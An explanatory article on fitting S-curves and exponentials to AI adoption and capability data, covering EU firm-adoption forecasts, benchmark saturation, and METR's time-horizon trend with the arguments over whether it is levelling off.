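Torrecillas and colleagues developed their method for the European Commission, which wanted to know whether AI use by EU firms was on course to reach a 75% target in 2030. They set the ceiling at 80% to leave room above the target. They had only one observation of AI use, from 2021, which was not enough to estimate b, so they used the value for firms' use of big data, for which they had three observations. Their baseline forecast was that 17% of firms would use AI in 2030. According to Digital Watch's *EU's 2026 State of the Digital Decade report highlights progress*, the Commission's 2026 progress report found that nearly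 20% already did, after a 48% rise during 2025.

This error arose because the borrowed growth rate was too low and the one observation of AI use dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The 80% ceiling had little effect, since a curve at 17% is still far below it. The same equation gives the growth rate that a target requires. For adoption to rise from 20% in 2025 to 75% in 2030 under an 80% ceiling, the growth rate b would have to be about 0.76 a year, compared with about 0.50 for the rise during 2025.

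Some commercial forecasters expect a slowdown soon. EMARKETER's *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate* forecasts that growth in weekly American users of generative AI will fall from 33.4% in 2026 to 8.2% in 2027. If adoption follows a logistic curve, a drop that sharp would put the number of users within 3% of its ceiling in 2027. Digital Today reported that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, also expects an S-curve. Citadel argues that automation will raise the cost of computing until AI costs more than labour, at which point companies will stop replacing workers. That would not necessarily limit adoption, because companies can use AI without replacing anyone.

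### Comparisons with the PC and the internet

Forecasters can also use the growth rate of an older technology whose curve is complete. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its adoption timeline partly on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing. The forecast depends heavily on which technology the forecaster picks, as the European case shows.

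In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared generative AI with the personal computer (PC) and the internet, counting years from each technology's first mass-market product. Their surveys found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. An earlier round had found nearly 40% two years after launch, while PCs took three years to reach 20%, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. The researchers attribute the lead over the PC to faster adoption at home, probably because generative AI is cheaper and more portable. Adoption at work has been about as fast as the PC's was in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects*. The PC's growth rate is therefore a more plausible guide to generative AI use at work than at home,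 where most people already owned a device that could run ChatGPT.

### Does organisational change slow AI down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly. They think the limit is how fast people, organisations and institutions can change how they work. They cite electricity as a precedent. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they redesigned whole factories around electric power.

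Individuals have adopted AI much faster than that. Students at one selective American college reached 80% adoption in under two years, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). Adoption sped up as the models improved, with 20% of current users having started in autumn 2023 and 31% in autumn 2024. Employees also sometimes adopt AI at work without waiting for management. The Census working paper found that employees used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, although only 18% of firms used it in a business function.

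All of this is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is about how work changes, not how many people use a tool. The evidence so far mostly supports that claim. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Yet the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They did expect a 1.4% productivity gain over the next three. Among adopting firms in the Census study, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions. Fast growth in the number of adopters is therefore weak evidence against slow diffusion in their sense. Hours of use, or the number of processes a firm has redesigned, would be a better test.

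### What a count of adopters misses

Hybrid corn had one S-curve for farmers who had tried it and a later one for the acreage planted with it. AI has a similar gap between adoption and depth of use. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% did so daily. The median firm in Ramp's data spent $11.38 per employee a month on AI, while the top 1% spent about $7,450, though both count equally as adopters. Ramp began tracking spending per employee in June 2026 because, it said, the share of firms using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", although the share in its own index was 56% the following month.

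Some adopters also stop using AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* defines an adopter as any firm that has ever paid for an AI service, and a user as a firm that pays in the period concerned. The number of adopters can never fall under this definition, so it can follow a smooth S-curve even while firms stop paying. Mousicos cites S&P Global's finding that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their generative AI pilot projects, up from 17% a year earlier.

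The standard curves can fit even a count of current users poorly. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) followed an AI document tool for 18 months among 1,200 employees of a large company. The company first offered the tool as a chat window, then built it into the workflow, and finally let it automate tasks. Weekly use dipped and later recovered. Logistic and Bass curves, which never fall, had typical errors more than four times as large as those of a model with two components.

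The tool changed while the company was rolling it out, and other AI models are also improving as they spread. Better models can raise the ceiling, as better hybrids did for corn. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls the error of setting the ceiling too low "low ceiling bias" and replaces the single logistic with the sum of three, one each for older machine learning and automation, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous AI. Their ceilings are 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5 on a ten-point scale. The sum can keep rising after one wave levels off, but it needs nine parameters instead of three. Since early data cannot determine even one ceiling, the forecaster has to assume the ceilings of the later waves.

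## Forecasting AI benchmark scores with an S-curve

No model can score more than 100% on an AI benchmark, so forecasters know the S-curve's ceiling in advance. They avoid the main difficulty in forecasting adoption, which is estimating the ceiling. The limit also guarantees that every benchmark's scores will level off, however fast the models improve.

### Why steady progress produces an S-shaped score

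Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate a model's score to its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steep when the questions are all about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to very hard. Suppose α is 2, D is 3, and the best model's capability rises by 1 every year:

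| Year | Capability C | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 38 |
| 4 | 4 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 10 |

The models improve by the same amount each year, but the gain in score drops from 38 points to 10 because the score is nearing the test's maximum. Going from 88% to 98% takes nearly five times the capability gain of going from 45% to 55%. More generally, if capability rises by g a year, the score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate b equal to αg.

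The S-curve for a real test may not run from 0% to 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and errors in the answer key can keep the best possible score below 100%. A forecaster can estimate both limits by inspecting the test, which leaves only the midpoint and the growth rate to fit.

Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of ability, but many models have scores on several, and the overlap puts all of them on one scale. On that scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, with no sign of levelling off. The equation contains no dates, so it does not assume this steady improvement. But the result does depend on treating capability as a single number, which is only roughly right. Claude models,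 for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

### Ceilings estimated from scores

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated the ceiling from the data instead. For each of five well-known benchmarks, he fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the record score at each date up to December 2025. He chose between them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, but differences of less than about 2 mean little.

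| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Ceiling of chosen curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (line) |
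| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (line) |

The logistic and Gompertz curves fit the MMLU and GPQA Diamond scores about equally well, so the data cannot show whether growth was symmetric. Both curves have four parameters here, which is a lot for seven or eight points. On MMLU, the logistic's AIC was 1.1 lower than the straight line's, but the usual small-sample correction would add at least 17 more to the logistic's AIC than to the straight line's.

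Krakauer reads the 104% ceiling for HumanEval as a sign that scores had not yet saturated. Fixing the ceiling at 100% would have avoided the impossible value, though a straight line will also pass 100% if extended far enough. The 92% ceiling for GPQA Diamond is possible, but it implies that even the best models will always miss about one question in twelve, which is a strong claim. Faulty questions could have that effect, and checking the questions would test this better than fitting a curve to eight scores.

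### Benchmark saturation

When the leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, called the result R, and used exp(−R²) as an index. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7.

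Benchmarks often saturate early. Of those released in the previous 24 months, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than 60 months old. That difference is not statistically significant on its own, but when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the benchmark properties together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors, with saturation higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with more questions.

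Part of the effect of test size comes from how the index is defined, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%, the index is about 0.91 for a test with 400 questions and 0.64 for one with 10,000. The count of 29 also depends on how the index treats test size. When the index treated it differently, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although the ranking changed little.

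Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them private. Benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate than others of similar age. The index does not require a high score, so it also counts a benchmark as saturated when the leading models are all stuck at the same low level. Such a benchmark can become useful again after a new training method appears, so a forecaster should not treat its plateau as the ceiling of the S-curve.

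### Early scores

Scores near zero are as uninformative as scores near 100%. Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A score of 1% puts the model 4.6/α below the benchmark's difficulty, but α is unknown at that stage, and a score of zero sets no limit on how far below the model is.

Benchmark scores can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. Leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Even the lower score implies an S-curve growth rate of about 8 a year, which would take a score from 10% to 90% in six to seven months.

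The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish about AI than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, as Todd recounts in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Predictions for the steep part of the curve easily miss by this much. If the curve's growth rate is 4 a year, a forecaster who expects 50% but has the timing wrong by six months will see 12% or 88%. Forecasting a range of dates for reaching a given score is often more informative than forecasting a score for a given date.

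### A measure without a ceiling

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that can keep rising. Its time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that a model finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR estimates how long skilled professionals need for each task, has the model attempt it several times, and fits

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

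The equation has the same form as Ho and colleagues' equation, with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty. They found that their capability scale predicts ln h fairly well (r² = 0.85). By their conversion, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, which means it doubles about every four months. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line when measured by capability, an exponential curve when measured by time horizon, and an S-curve when measured by the score on a single benchmark.

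Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure settles which of these shapes is real, because none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found direct evidence of this problem. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he let the data determine how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, a steady doubling time means that models improved faster after their time horizons reached 30 minutes than before.

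In METR's original trend, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, the long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. On the larger set, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

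### An inflection point in June 2025?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the same data fit a slowdown equally well. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Such estimates often fall close to the end of the data, and this one fell about five months before the date of the last model, November 2025.

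METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted this logistic curve to the horizon itself. This choice changes how much each model influences the fit. In METR's original estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. On the logarithmic scale, a 20% error counts equally for both. On the raw scale, the fit squares errors measured in minutes, so a 20% error counts about a thousand times as much for the newer model. The 2025 models therefore largely determined the logistic curve, and their horizons rose almost in a straight line on the raw scale.

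Models released on either side of June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly twice that, or 200 minutes. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues did not include it. The interval around that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this one result could not rule out their curve.

They also proposed a model with two components:

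h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base capability comes from larger models and more data. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each component follows its own logistic curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, keeps growing until the last inflection point and then levels off. A series of breakthroughs can therefore look like one exponential. They estimated the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

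They compared the fits by mean squared error. Taking square roots gives a typical error in minutes:

| Fit | Typical error (minutes) | What the fit optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 5.2 | error in the time horizon |
| Two components, logistic | 14.3 | probability of the task results |
| METR's exponential | 18.4 | error in the logarithm of the time horizon |
| Two components, spline (a flexible curve) | 22.6 | probability of the task results |
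| Two components, exponential | 53.6 | probability of the task results |

Only the single logistic curve was fitted to do well on the measure used for the comparison, and the last row shows how much this matters. The two-component exponential has nearly three times the error of METR's exponential. If both had been fitted by the same criterion, it could not have fit worse, because it becomes a plain exponential as its reasoning term shrinks to zero.

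Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, note that their models have more parameters and that they tested each fit on the same data it was fitted to, and describe a plateau as plausible rather than proven. Their two-component model also assumes that no further breakthrough will follow reasoning. The later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still says the aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous alternative.

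### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end, about 320 minutes, is well above 200 minutes. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

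In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander ranks the logistic fit first among misidentified sigmoids, ahead of the solar and birth-rate projections, because the next model's result was far above the curve. By default, he expects a trend to last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law, and he thinks anyone who expects an earlier end should explain what will cause it. One of his examples resembles the two-component model, though. Airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engines, each of which reached its limits, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI will have another breakthrough in time, which neither side can determine from the curve.

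Opus 4.6's time horizon rules out a ceiling near 200 minutes, but not an S-curve with a later inflection point. METR rejects logistic fits because it sees no slowdown and because small changes in such data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes". Its measurements also do little to distinguish between possible exponential growth rates. Starting from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 5.3 hours, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days predict horizons of about 7, 8 and 10 hours for a model released two and a half months later. All three predictions fall within METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

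The intervals are so wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, none takes over 30 hours, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31. For the others it relied on estimates. METR also examined how far the result for Opus 4.6 depends on the analysis:

- Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
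- Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success cuts it to 9 hours. Better results lower the horizon here because a few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow.
- Correcting for errors in the human times might cut it by about 30%, though METR could not exclude anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but the tasks limit how high METR can reliably measure it. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

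The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more certain than their level. In November 2026, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

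### Tests and work inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions whether the time horizon describes real work. He compared figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI with METR-style estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is a continuously updated version of the scale of Ho and colleagues. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

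The exact ratios are unreliable because 26.7 hours is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. A large gap is plausible, though, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while much company work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and when graders judge the work as a whole. It expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

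A difference in growth rates would be a stronger objection than a difference in levels. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains at different levels, which would mean company work follows the same path with a delay. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short time to estimate a growth rate, but if the difference lasts, the delay will keep growing.
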